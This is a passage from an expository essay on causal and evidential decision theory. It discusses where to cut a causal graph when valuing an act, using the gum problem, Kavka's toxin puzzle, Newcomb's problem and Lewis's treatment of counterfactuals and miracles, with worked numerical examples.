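Cutting at the gene makes chewing look even worse than EDT does. The gap between chewers and abstainers is 79.3 percentage points, compared with 61.1 under EDT, which conditions on the act. The gap is wider because the cut compares people who definitely carry the gene with people who definitely don't, while chewing is only imperfect evidence of the gene.

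A stronger link between gene and behaviour would not fix the problem. Suppose that every carrier chewed and every non-carrier abstained. Cutting at the gene would then mean comparing an 89% death rate for chewing with 11% for abstaining, but cutting at the act would still favour chewing, because the death rates for each combination of gene and act, and the agent's uncertainty about the gene, would be the same as before.

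Cuts further back usually have more paths to the outcome that bypass the decision. The state of the world a thousand years ago influences a person's decision about gum, but it also influences their diet, the medicine available to them, and whether they exist. Setting the remote past to a state that would have led to chewing would change these things too, so very little of the resulting death rate would be due to the gum.

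A cause much nearer the act can create the same difficulty. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn compares two hypothetical cases in which smoking is harmless. The first is the smoking version of the gum problem, where Spohn gives the usual causal verdict that a person with the desire to smoke may as well smoke. In the second, the desire causes cancer. Spohn says that in this case one should not smoke, and that a rational person should not even have the desire.

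The second verdict is plausible for someone who can still avoid or get rid of the desire. For someone who has the desire and cannot get rid of it, refusing the cigarette gives up the pleasure and leaves the cause of the cancer in place. Cutting at the desire is appropriate only if the person's deliberation can determine what they desire. Spohn's model assumes something close to this, since it treats the beliefs, the desires and the resulting intention as a single variable.

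### A cause that only makes the act likelier

The settling condition can also fail when there is no bypassing path. Suppose that the gene inclines people to chew but has no effect of its own on abscesses, and that everybody has the death rates of non-carriers, 8% with gum and 11% without. A cut at the gene then gives:

P(death | do(gene)) = 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 8.3%

P(death | do(no gene)) = 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 10.7%

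Neither figure is the death rate for an option. Each is an average of the rates for chewing and abstaining, weighted by how often people with that genetic make-up do each. In general, if C affects the outcome only through the act, and nothing else influences both the act and the outcome:

E[U | do(C=c)] = Σₐ P(a | do(C=c)) E[U | do(A=a)]

In this example the averaging only reduces the advantage of chewing from 3 percentage points to 2.4, so chewing still comes out ahead. With only two options, the better one always stays ahead under this formula, as long as the cause makes that option more likely.

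A third option can reverse the order. Imagine a diner for whom one glass of wine is worth 5 units, no wine is worth 0, and finishing the bottle is worth −60. In a strict mood the diner never drinks. In a relaxed mood the diner has one glass on nine evenings out of ten and finishes the bottle on the tenth. Setting the mood gives:

E[U | do(relaxed)] = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−60) = −1.5

E[U | do(strict)] = 0

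A cut at the mood therefore favours no wine, while a cut at the act favours one glass. If the diner is at the table and able to stop after one, −1.5 is irrelevant, because it includes an option the diner is not going to take. If instead the diner can choose the mood beforehand but will have no control over the drinking afterwards, the moods are the options, and −1.5 is the correct value for the relaxed one. The two cases have the same arrows and probabilities but differ in which variable the diner's deliberation sets.

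### Cutting too late

One can also cut downstream of the decision. In an example from *Intervention*, a student chooses between studying and going to a party. Studying guarantees a pass, and a pass guarantees a prize:

Behaviour → Test → Prize

Mathematically, one can intervene on any of the three variables. The chapter points out that only the behaviour is under the student's direct control, and compares directly setting the prize to an act of God. Setting the test result to "pass" predicts the prize correctly but leaves the behaviour unchanged. If the student values parties, the calculation therefore omits the loss from missing one, because behaviour causes that loss by a path that bypasses the test.

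The settling condition can fail in this direction too. A poor darts player deciding whether to aim at the bullseye should not calculate what would happen if the dart hit it. The player can decide only where to aim, so a cut at the dart's landing place would treat an unlikely success as an option.

These mistakes are easy to spot because a test result or a dart's landing place is plainly separate from the decision. The mistake is harder to see when the cut falls at the bodily act, because people usually speak of deciding on an act and performing it as one event. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, described a case in which they are separate events.

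An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check whether you have that intention. You do not need to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you are free to change your mind.

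Intention → Scan → Money

Intention → Drinking → Illness

Stipulate that the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, and let m be the probability that the money has arrived. A cut at the drinking gives:

U(drink) = m × $1,000,000 − $10,000

U(do not drink) = m × $1,000,000

Not drinking is better by $10,000 whatever m is. To cut at the intention instead, let r be the probability that someone who intends to drink goes through with it, and assume that someone without the intention never drinks:

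U(intend) = $1,000,000 − r × $10,000

U(do not intend) = $0

Having the intention is worth at least $990,000, even if it always leads to the illness. Cutting the graph at the drinking leaves this value out, because the money depends on the intention through a path that doesn't include the drinking.

The calculation that cuts the graph at the drinking is correct for someone deciding tomorrow afternoon whether to drink, because the scan is over by then and the decision can affect only the illness. Relying on it tonight, when the intention is still open, would be a mistake.

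The puzzle is whether you can really choose tonight to form the intention. Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, and that you have no reason to drink. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink. You also know that tomorrow you will see no point in drinking, and you cannot intend to drink while planning to change your mind. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control, much like beliefs, which you cannot adopt just because it would benefit you to hold them.

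The contract forbids the obvious ways round this. For example, you may not use hypnosis, or sign an agreement to give up your fortune if you fail to drink, which would give drinking a new effect on your finances. Kavka also rules out treating drinking as evidence that the money has arrived, because either you are the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers.

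*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement that ordinary rational agents could not form the intention simply by deciding to. If that is right, a cut at the intention has the same defect as a cut at the gene: it shows that the intention would be good to have, but not that the agent can choose it.

Spohn disagrees, and draws two graphs to explain why. In the first, you decide after the scan, when you are standing in front of the toxin. The decision can then affect only the drinking, so you should refuse. In the second, you decide before midnight, so the decision influences both the scan and the drinking. Every arrow is an ordinary causal arrow pointing forwards in time, and deciding to drink has the better effects. Spohn adds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so an agent who has decided in this sense will drink the toxin the next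 day.

This is a good account of what an early decision would achieve, but it depends on people being able to avoid reopening a decision once the reason for it has gone. Kavka's agent apparently can't do this, but someone who can should cut the graph at the early decision.

van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, find the same tension when they add the formation of the intention to a decision tree as a separate move. The plan with the highest payoff is to form the intention to drink and then not drink. But their model also requires consistency, so that anyone who plans to form an intention to do something also plans to do it. No plan in the toxin puzzle can both maximise the payoff and meet this requirement. Including the intention as a variable makes its effects visible without settling whether a rational agent could exploit them.

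Some philosophers try to remove the conflict by arguing that if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to drink. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects two arguments for this view, one of them David Gauthier's. The dispute may matter little for where to cut the graph, since both sides can agree that the million dollars is an effect of the intention, not of drinking.

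More ordinary intentions also have effects of their own, which van Hees and Roy call autonomous consequences. They discuss Michael Bratman's example of two bomber pilots, each of whom knows that their bombs will kill the children in a school. One pilot intends the deaths in order to terrorise the population, while the other intends only to destroy the munitions plant next door. A court may be more likely to convict the first of a war crime. A model that contains only the options "bomb" and "do not bomb" cannot represent this difference in their prospects, because both pilots choose "bomb".

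Someone who decides on Monday to give a speech on Friday may sleep badly all week, even if the organisers cancel the event on Friday morning. Cutting the graph at the speech leaves out the lost sleep, because it results from Monday's decision.

### What "as close as possible to the decision" means

On the causal view, the cut should be made at the decision node, D, which must be a variable that the agent's deliberation can set, so the gene is excluded. The common summary that the cut should come as late as possible is not quite right, because a cut at the last bodily movement can miss effects of the decision, as the toxin puzzle and the speech show.

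The irrelevance result then shows how far one can safely move the cut:

- Moving it upstream, to a cause C, is safe if C settles D and every path from C to the outcome passes through D.
- Moving it downstream, to an effect V, is safe if D settles V and every path from D to the outcome passes through V.

If moving the cut upstream violates the path condition, the calculation includes effects that do not come from the decision, such as the gene's effect on abscesses. If moving it downstream violates the condition, the calculation leaves out effects that do come from the decision, such as the billionaire's payment. If settling fails in either direction, the calculation assesses something other than the option.

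"Close" therefore means close in the causal graph, not close in time. A coin toss from a year ago can be a good place to cut if it settles the act and affects nothing else, but a craving that began one second before the act is a bad place if it also damages the agent's health and the agent could not help having it.

Most everyday choices don't need this precision. Deciding to chew reliably leads to chewing and has no other significant effect, so cutting at the choice or at the movement of the jaw gives the same answer. The rule matters when the decision can affect the outcome by a path that bypasses the act. Then one has to know when the agent is deciding and what the deliberation can determine. An agent with Spohn's powers of commitment should cut at the intention before midnight, whereas anyone deciding the next afternoon should cut at the drinking.

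Those who favour an upstream cut in Newcomb's problem can accept the whole rule and still say that the agent's deliberation sets something earlier than the taking of the boxes. Spohn, for example, argues that a rational person may have been committed to taking one box all along and only discovers the commitment by deliberating. Spohn concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of the account.

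## Four arguments for cutting at the decision itself

The irrelevance result shows how far one can move a cut from the decision without changing the answer. Someone who would rather start at the agent's policy or disposition can reasonably ask why the decision should be the starting point. The four main arguments for starting there are based on what an option deserves credit for, the need for a definite answer, the stability of the agent's own standards, and what a deliberating agent controls.

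### Credit

1. An option deserves credit or blame only for what it would bring about.
2. An act can be evidence about an outcome because it helps to cause the outcome, or because it is a sign of something else that does.
3. A cut at the decision keeps the first kind of evidence and removes the second.
4. A cut at an earlier cause credits the option with whatever that cause does by other routes. Making no cut credits it with everything it is a sign of.
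5. Therefore one should compare options by cutting at the decision.

The first premise underlies Lewis's complaint, in his 1981 paper on CDT, that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control. The second and third are more technical, and the philosopher James Joyce shows how to make them exact in *Causal reasoning and backtracking* (2009). In his example, a student called Jacob crams frantically before an exam. Cramming helps a little, but it is also a sign that Jacob has not studied all term, so seeing him cram should lower our expectations of his result.

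Joyce splits the change in the outcome's probability into a forward part, which runs from the act to its effects, and a backtracking part, which runs back through the act's causes. The forward part is the probability of the outcome under a cut at the act, minus the average of that probability over all the options, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each. The backtracking part is the rest of the total change.

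In the gum problem, with the figures used earlier, the overall probability of death is 50.35%. Learning that somebody chews raises it to 80.9%, a change of 30.55 percentage points. The probability of death is 48.5% under a cut at chewing and 55% under a cut at abstaining, which average 51.75%. The two parts are therefore:

Forward part: 48.5 − 51.75 = −3.25 points

Backtracking part: 30.55 − (−3.25) = +33.8 points

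The gum gets credit for a small reduction in risk, and the alarming remainder is news about the gene.

According to Joyce, this split comes out the same whether we understand causation through interventions, Lewis's counterfactuals or Skyrms's causal hypotheses, provided we describe the case correctly. The split does not require a real intervention either. We can suppose that an event occurs and consider only what it causes, even if we believe it could never happen without revealing something about its origins. This deals with Schwarz's worry that a suitable intervention may not exist. But it shows only that the forward part is well defined, and a defender of EDT can agree about that and still want to choose by the total.

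The main objection to the argument is that its first premise assumes what one-boxers deny, since they think an option's value as news matters to choice. They can also point out that one-boxers end up far richer on average. Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. In a passage Stern quotes, Lewis admitted that this answer was "one more piece of two-boxist doctrine that one-boxers may consistently deny".

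A better reply starts from cases outside the dispute. In *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, the philosopher Huw Price recalls Nancy Cartwright's example of a letter from an insurance company whose customers live longer than average. But buying a policy does not make people live longer. Cartwright argued that we need causal laws to distinguish effective strategies, like exercise, from ineffective ones, like buying the policy. Almost everyone accepts the distinction in this case, and the first premise explains why.

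But other principles also explain the verdict in the insurance case. Someone who already knows their own health and habits learns nothing more about their lifespan by buying a policy, so EDT can reach the same verdict through the tickle defence. The case therefore gives the first premise some support but doesn't show that the premise extends to predictors.

Even some causal decision theorists think that the premise needs refining. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow distinguishes two kinds of good news an act can carry. It can reveal that the world is already good in ways the agent does not control, which is no reason to act, or that the act would do good, which is a reason. Egan's button seems to involve the second kind of news, since pressing it is a sign that pressing it would kill the agent. A simple cut at the act ignores both kinds. If Gallow is right,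 the credit argument rules out acting on news about how good the world already is, but it does not show that the simple cut gives the right advice about the button.

### Uniqueness

1. To guide a choice, the question "what would happen if I did this?" needs a definite answer.
2. A cut at the act gives one, because everything upstream keeps the probability it already has.
3. Many different histories could have led to the same act, each with side effects of its own.
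4. If one also changes the act's causes, the question has no definite answer until somebody picks a history, and nothing about the option says which to pick.
5. Therefore one should cut at the act.

Suppose a commuter who usually cycles to work wonders what some day next month would be like if they drove. They might drive because of rain, illness or the theft of their bicycle. However they travel, rain costs them $10 in inconvenience, illness costs $50 and theft costs $200. They can still cycle after a theft because a neighbour will always lend them a bicycle. Driving is worth $3 more than cycling in every case, and an uneventful day of cycling counts as zero.

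Suppose at most one of these misfortunes happens on any morning. The commuter drives on 5% of mornings without one and 80% of mornings with one, or 20% of mornings overall.

| What has happened | Probability on any morning | Probability given that the commuter drives | Value of the day if the commuter drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 80% | 20% | $3 |
| Rain | 15% | 60% | −$7 |
| Illness | 4% | 16% | −$47 |
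| Theft | 1% | 4% | −$197 |

The value of driving could be any of the four figures in the last column, depending on the history one imagines. Someone who imagines driving because their bicycle was stolen will think driving is a disaster, even though driving did not cause the theft.

An obvious objection is that nobody has to pick one history. One can consider them all and take an average. The average needs weights, however, and the natural weights are the probabilities of the histories given the act, since one is asking how the act would have come about. For the commuter this gives:

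0.20 × $3 + 0.60 × (−$7) + 0.16 × (−$47) + 0.04 × (−$197) = −$19

By the same method, cycling is worth about −$1.38, so driving looks worse by more than $17.

This is exactly the calculation that EDT recommends. Let c range over a list of possible histories, exactly one of which is actual, and let a be the act. The proof that the average equals the act's evidential value takes four steps:

1. By definition, E[U | a, c] = Σₒ u(o) P(o | a, c).
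2. By the product rule, P(c | a) P(o | a, c) = P(o, c | a).
3. Since exactly one history is actual, Σ_c P(o, c | a) = P(o | a).
4. Therefore Σ_c P(c | a) E[U | a, c] = Σₒ u(o) P(o | a) = E[U | a].

The last expression is V(a), the value EDT assigns to the act. The proof uses only the rules of probability, so it holds however finely one divides the histories and however far back they go. Cutting upstream and then averaging in this way therefore gives the same value as making no cut at all.

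Using the histories' original probabilities doesn't avoid this result if each history settles the act. Only some histories lead to driving, so one has to drop the rest and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The rescaled probability of each remaining history is P(c)/P(a), which is P(c | a) again.

If the histories leave the act open, as the commuter's do, one can keep all of them at their original weights. Driving is then worth:

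0.80 × $3 + 0.15 × (−$7) + 0.04 × (−$47) + 0.01 × (−$197) = −$2.50

Cycling is worth −$5.50, so driving comes out ahead by $3, which is the benefit it actually brings. But these weights give the result of a cut at the act. Joyce uses the formula that Pearl calls adjustment for direct causes, in which c lists the values of all the act's direct causes:

E[U | do(a)] = Σ_c P(c) E[U | a, c]

Subtracting this from the evidential value shows where the two theories part:

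V(a) − E[U | do(a)] = Σ_c [P(c | a) − P(c)] E[U | a, c]

They agree about the value of the act given each history, so they can disagree only when the act changes the probabilities of the histories. For the commuter, this change accounts for the whole $16.50 difference between −$19 and −$2.50.

The proof won't trouble a defender of EDT, who wanted V(a) anyway. They will add that the commuter can look out of the window before deciding, and that EDT also favours driving by $3 once the commuter knows about the weather, their health and the bicycle. The proof has more force against someone who wants a theory of counterfactuals distinct from EDT, because they need a reason to choose one upstream place and one way of setting it.

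The second premise also needs qualifying, because the commuter could take the motorway or the back roads, and a cut at "drive" does not specify which. In his original account of counterfactual probabilities, Lewis assumed that each possible world has a single most similar world in which the supposition is true. Peter Gärdenfors allowed for ties by spreading the probability over several worlds. Joyce once suggested sharing it equally among them, but later argued that the shares should follow how likely the agent already thought each world was. A cut at the act therefore involves some averaging too, but it averages over ways of performing the act and leaves the probabilities of the act's causes unchanged.

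The answer is unique only once the causal facts are settled. In a hypothetical drug trial of Joyce's, 25% of patients under 25 recover with the drug and 67% without it. Between 25 and 65, the figures are 83% and 50%. If the two groups are pooled, 60% recover either way and the drug seems to do nothing. Whether to pool them depends on whether age affects how the drug works, and one can't tell this from the recovery rates alone. The argument therefore establishes that a cut at the act has one value relative to a given causal graph, but people who draw different graphs of Newcomb's problem can still get different answers.

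### Stability

1. An agent should rank options by the beliefs and desires he or she has when deciding.
2. Those beliefs and desires are upstream of the decision, so a cut at their causes can change them.
3. If they change from one option to the next, the comparison no longer uses the agent's own standards.
4. Any reason for moving the cut from the act to its cause is also a reason for moving it to the cause of that cause, so nothing marks where the retreat should stop.
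5. A cut at the decision avoids both problems.

A vegetarian is choosing between a steak and a salad. The most likely history in which they order the steak might be one in which they grew up on a cattle farm and never minded eating animals. Suppose the steak is worth −10 units to the actual diner and 6 to the one from the farm, and the salad is worth 4 to both. If we score each meal by the values of the diner imagined ordering it, the steak wins by 6 to 4, but that gives the actual diner no reason to order it.

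Someone who favours an upstream cut can reply that the agent calculates with their present utilities. The vegetarian can imagine a different upbringing without adopting the values it would have produced, and by their present values, a life of contented meat-eating may rank very low. Likewise, the agent uses their present probabilities even when considering what they would otherwise have believed.

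This answers most of the first complaint, but not all of it, because enjoyment is part of the outcome as well as part of the standard. A vegetarian who values enjoyment will count the farm-raised diner's pleasure in favour of the steak, although the actual diner would feel only disgust. This is the error that the credit argument already describes, because the upbringing affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the order.

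The complaint about stopping is stronger on its own. If the agent's disposition is a better place to cut than the act because it helps to produce the act, then the upbringing that produced the disposition should be better still, and so on back to the remote past. An upstream theorist therefore needs a rule for where to stop. One candidate is to cut at the nearest common cause of the act and the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, that is the disposition the predictor studied rather than the agent's upbringing.

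But in the gum problem the same rule puts the cut at the gene, and cutting there leads to the advice not to chew a protective gum. An upstream theorist who wants to one-box and still chew the gum has to explain why a disposition is a suitable place to cut and a gene is not. The usual answers appeal to the agent's policy or to a computation that the agent shares with the predictor. If either answer works, it determines where to stop, so the regress shows that the upstream view needs an explanation but does not refute it.

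Causal decision theorists face a smaller version of the same demand. As the toxin puzzle showed, they too have to decide whether to cut at the intention, the choice or the bodily movement. They cut at the variable that the agent's deliberation can set, so their answer relies on a claim about what the agent controls.

### Control

1. A deliberating agent should let vary only what the deliberation settles, together with its effects.
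2. Deliberation settles the act.
3. It does not settle the act's causes, which are already in place.
4. Therefore one should cut at the act and keep its causes fixed.

The best-known source for this idea is a 1929 manuscript by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who was asking why we think of the past as settled and the future as depending on what we do. Ramsey claimed that while I am deciding, my possible choices are irrelevant to my beliefs about the past and affect only the probability of the future. In a sense, he wrote, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Other people can still treat my act as a sign of what came before it, and so can I later.

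Ramsey did not say why this should be so. Price explains it as an extension of the familiar conflict between knowing and choosing. Something is wrong with saying that I know how I will vote but am still making up my mind. If I cannot treat my choice as known while I am making it, perhaps I cannot treat my evidence as making it likely either. Some philosophers summarise this by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

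Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find support for it in Ramsey's method of measuring belief through bets. While the commuter is still deciding, a bet that pays $100 if they drive and nothing if they cycle may well lead them to drive for the money. That wouldn't show how likely they thought they were to drive, because the bet itself makes driving more attractive. A bet on what they will do next month could still measure their belief, because they are not yet considering that choice.

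Joyce rejects the slogan because he thinks agents do have beliefs about what they will decide. He argues that these beliefs are self-fulfilling. As an option comes to look better, the agent grows more confident of deciding on it, and this confidence helps cause the decision, so the belief provides evidence for itself. Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any earlier evidence about what they are likely to do, which he calls the evidential autonomy thesis.

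Liu and Price argue that the disagreement is largely about words, because Ramsey would use "intention" for what Joyce calls a belief. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, warns against conflating such accounts. David Velleman, for example, identifies decisions with beliefs about actions, whereas Joyce and Jenann Ismael identify them with beliefs about decisions. Still, the central idea has support on both sides of the debate, as Joyce quotes both Pearl, who favours a causal theory, and Price, who favours an evidential one, in defence of similar claims.

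But evidential autonomy alone does not support a cut at the act. It concerns evidence about which act the agent will choose, and EDT never uses the probability of the act, only the probabilities of outcomes given the act. An agent facing the boxes may have no opinion about what they will do and still think that, if they take only the opaque box, it is 99% likely to be full. Liu and Price note that Ramsey allowed for a degree of belief in p given q without any definite degree of belief in q.

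The argument depends on Ramsey's stronger claim that the act is probabilistically independent of the past. Independence is symmetric, so if P(a | c) = P(a) for every history c, then P(c | a) = P(c). Substituting P(c) for P(c | a) in the formulas from the commuter's case gives V(a) = E[U | do(a)]. An agent who accepts Ramsey's claim can therefore follow EDT and get the causal answer without deleting an arrow.

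Price goes further and argues that the distinction between cause and effect comes from the standpoint of deliberating agents. If so, the argument from control does not have to assume CDT or any prior notion of causation.

But the stronger claim is hard to reconcile with Newcomb's problem, in which the act and the prediction match 99% of the time. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, eventually concluded that agents with so much evidence about such correlations are not making decisions at all. Joyce replies in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006) that these agents' beliefs about what they are about to do are so closely tied to the causes of the act that the agents can create evidence strong enough to outweigh any earlier correlation. This may be true of evidence about the act, but it is weaker support for the claim that the act is no evidence about what is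 in the box, because the predictor could have been right 99% of the time about people who felt just as free and made up their minds in the same way.

Price also thinks Ramsey was wrong to treat the whole past as fixed. Michael Dummett, discussing prayers about past events, argued that an agent can coherently believe they affect a past event if they cannot find out about it before acting. The agent in Newcomb's problem cannot see into the opaque box before choosing, but somebody else could. Dummett's exception is most secure when the event is unknowable beforehand even in principle, so it is unclear whether it covers the box. If it does, Ramsey's view of agency no longer requires the agent to treat the contents as fixed.

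An upstream theorist can accept that agents should vary only what they settle but object to the third premise. On this view, someone who decides to take one box also settles that they are the kind of agent who takes one box, which is what the predictor was trying to detect.

The reply is that "settles" can mean either bringing something about or ending the agent's uncertainty about it. Deciding to take one box makes the agent someone who took one box today, and it may strengthen a habit. If the predictor will use today's choice to fill another box next week, a cut at the decision counts the resulting benefit, because it is downstream. But the disposition that the predictor examined yesterday already existed, and today's decision only reveals it. Similarly, someone who chews the gum may learn that they probably carry the gene, but chewing does not give it to them.

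This reply is convincing if a disposition is like a gene, a standing condition that pushes the agent towards a choice. It is less convincing if having the disposition means responding to certain reasons, and deliberating is how the agent responds to them. The reply also has trouble with Stern's case of the perfect predictor, where varying the act while keeping the agent's earlier behaviour fixed means supposing something the agent knows is impossible. Joyce's account of causal supposition allows this. But the agent then makes the supposition because it isolates what the act would cause, so the argument rests on the premise about credit that one-boxers rejected, and no longer on what the agent controls.

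### What someone outside CDT can accept

These arguments give a committed evidentialist little reason to change their mind. They reject the claim that only an option's effects count in its favour, and they welcome the result that averaging over histories gives V(a). The regress doesn't threaten them because they make no upstream cut. They may accept evidential autonomy, as Price does, but they can then ignore predictions of their act and still consider what the act would reveal. Ramsey's independence claim would lead them to the causal answer if they could believe that it holds in Newcomb's problem.

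The arguments are harder to answer for a one-boxer who agrees that counterfactuals should guide choice but wants the cut further upstream. The proof about averages applies whatever this person thinks about causation, so if they stay neutral between the histories that might have led to the act, they fall back into EDT. They have to name one place for the cut, explain why that place is not a gene or a childhood, and show that deliberating settles what happens there. An undecided reader can reasonably ask for all of this before moving the cut, though Newcomb's problem gives the one-boxer a motive to try to provide it.

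## How late an imagined history should depart from the actual one

People who wonder what would have happened if they had acted differently usually imagine a course of events that matches the real one up to some moment and then departs from it. Choosing that moment is much like choosing where to cut the causal graph. CDT requires this choice because Gibbard and Harper's version values an act by what would happen if the agent performed it.

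### Reasoning back to different causes

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) discusses two men, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is normally generous, would help him.

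The second line of thought is a backtracking counterfactual, in which we reason from a supposed event back to different earlier causes. Lewis accepts that such a counterfactual can be true in the right conversation, and notes that speakers tend to mark it with "would have to have". But people soon go back to holding the past fixed. Asked whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask, they will say no, since Jack would refuse him anyway. On this usual reading, Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks despite the quarrel.

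Experiments give this claim some support. In *Do We "do"?*, Steven Sloman and David Lagnado (2005) described simple causal systems to participants, such as a billiard ball that moves a second, which moves a third. They then asked whether the first ball would still move if the second could not. In six studies, people tended to say that the cause would still occur when the description was causal, but not consistently when it said only "if A then B". In two of the studies, people drew conclusions about the cause when somebody had merely observed the effect, but not when somebody had intervened on it.

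However, saying that a ball "could not" move suggests outside interference, and nothing interferes with Jim. In *Two Causal Theories of Counterfactual Conditionals*, Lance Rips (2010) tested people directly on backtracking conditionals. Neither a theory based on surgery nor a rival that permits backtracking predicted their answers correctly. People therefore seem to leave the past unchanged often, but not with every wording.

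### Nixon and the button

Kit Fine used an example to object to Lewis's reliance on the most similar possible worlds. Suppose President Nixon had a button for starting a nuclear war. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's theory seems to imply that there would have been no war.

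Lewis replied by working out what kind of similarity would give the right answer. He assumed that the laws are deterministic and the launch system flawless, and compared four worlds in which Nixon presses the button.

| World | Up to the press | After the press |
|---|---|---|
| Late departure | Exactly like ours until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against our laws | Events follow our laws, and there is a holocaust |
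| No miracle | Different from ours at every earlier time | Events follow our laws |
| Failed signal | As in the late departure | A second small miracle stops the signal, but Nixon's fingerprint, his memories and the warmed wire remain |
| Perfect cover-up | As in the late departure | A vast miracle removes every trace, and the world matches ours exactly from then on |

A "miracle" here is an event in the imagined world that breaks the laws of our world but not those of the imagined world, since a law has no exceptions in the world it governs.

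For the late departure to count as most similar, Lewis ranks the considerations as follows:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of exact match with our world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

The perfect cover-up fails on the first consideration, and the world with no miracle fails on the second because it never matches ours exactly. The world where the signal fails never returns to an exact match, so it does no better on the second consideration, and it does worse on the third because it needs an extra miracle. Its lack of a nuclear war counts only under the fourth.

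Lewis chose the ranking to fit judgements about counterfactuals that people already make, so it describes a preference for late departures without justifying it. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, points out that one could also get Nixon's case right by banning miracles altogether and giving exact match no special weight. This would rule out both the failed signal and the late departure. Lewis answers that a ban leads to unlimited backtracking. Small differences tend to grow in both directions of time, so nobody could work out what the past would have to be like under the ban.

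The ranking is defined without reference to the direction of time. Lewis thinks the past stays fixed because a small miracle is enough to leave our history, while rejoining it exactly would take a very large one, since the traces of any event spread so quickly. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that this explanation fails for many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. If he is right, we need some other basis for holding the past fixed.

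### What a miracle and a cut leave in place

Surgery on a graph does not depend on this explanation, because the arrows already have a direction. Anyone who uses a graph therefore takes causation for granted, whereas Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. Stern reports that Woodward thinks this ambition prevents Lewis from giving a natural account of similarity, and that Woodward doubts people do or should judge by Lewis's criteria.

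In Nixon's case, the two methods give the same result. Cutting the arrows into the button press leaves his upbringing and the launch system as they were, and the missile launch follows from the remaining equations. The miracle preserves the same facts and leads to the same war. But the cut suspends only the equation for the button press, while the miracle breaks a law of nature somewhere in Nixon's brain.

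The extra neurons fire before Nixon presses the button, so the miracle cuts the causal graph slightly upstream of the press. By the irrelevance result, this is harmless if the neurons determine whether he presses the button and affect nothing else that matters. If they also gave him a fatal stroke, the imagined history would make his death look like an effect of pressing the button.

The methods can also treat later events differently. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, discusses a case credited to Sidney Morgenbesser where someone declines a bet on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air. The coin lands heads, and it seems true that they would have won if they had accepted. In a causal graph, the landing is not an effect of the bet, so one can leave it as it was. An exact match with actual history that ends just before the bet does not include the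 landing.

### The run-up

A miracle at the instant of the supposed event would often be too late. In Lewis's example, a match lies a foot from the striking surface. If the imagined history matched the actual one until the moment of striking, the match would have to travel a foot in no time. Lewis therefore allows a short transition in which the imagined history departs smoothly from the actual one. Frank Jackson put forward a similar account in 1977. Bennett had earlier objected to miracles, but in 2003 he accepted this as one of several reasonable ways to make counterfactuals precise.

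If there is a transition before the event, the very recent past depends on the event. Lewis hopes that the transition could usually go in many ways, so that no definite facts about the last few moments depend on the event. Otherwise his theory of causation would seem to imply that ordinary events cause things that happened just before them.

How long the transition lasts can also change the answer. Suppose a car drives straight across a junction at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. Would it have crashed if it had turned left? A car moving at speed v round a curve of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. Let the radius be 8 metres, and let the tyres grip up to 8 m/s². The highest safe speed is then √(8 × 8) = 8 metres per second. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s² from the moment when the imagined history departs from the actual one:

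| Run-up before the turn | Speed at the turn | Sideways acceleration needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 18 m/s | 40.5 m/s² | Crash |
| 2 seconds | 12 m/s | 18 m/s² | Crash |
| 3.5 seconds | 6 m/s | 4.5 m/s² | Safe turn |

The imagined car crashes only if the run-up, the time between the departure from actual history and the imagined event, is shorter than about three seconds. Maximising exact match with actual history favours the shortest run-up and therefore a crash. That is the right answer if we imagine a passenger suddenly grabbing the wheel, but most people would instead imagine the driver slowing down first.

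A driver deciding whether to turn doesn't have to choose between these histories. Four seconds before the junction, the driver can still decide to brake and turn, and the braking is then an effect of the decision. Half a second before the junction, the driver can only decide to swerve. Cutting at the decision gives the right answer at both times, because everything between the decision and the turn is downstream of the cut. What led up to the turn is a problem mainly when one starts from an event, such as the turn itself, and has to work out how it came about.

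An even earlier departure leads to backtracking. In an example from Jackson, Fred teeters on the edge of a tall building and then steps down. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred is not suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. The history that the second onlooker imagines has to depart early enough for somebody to put up a net. McNamara thinks that each remark can be true in its own context. But if Fred is deciding whether to jump and can see that there is no net, only the first remark is useful to him.

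### Betting on the past

Some philosophers object to the late departure because it relies on a miracle. Lewis calls laws deterministic if any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or not exactly alike for any stretch of time. If our laws are deterministic, an agent who obeyed them but acted differently would have had a different past all the way back.

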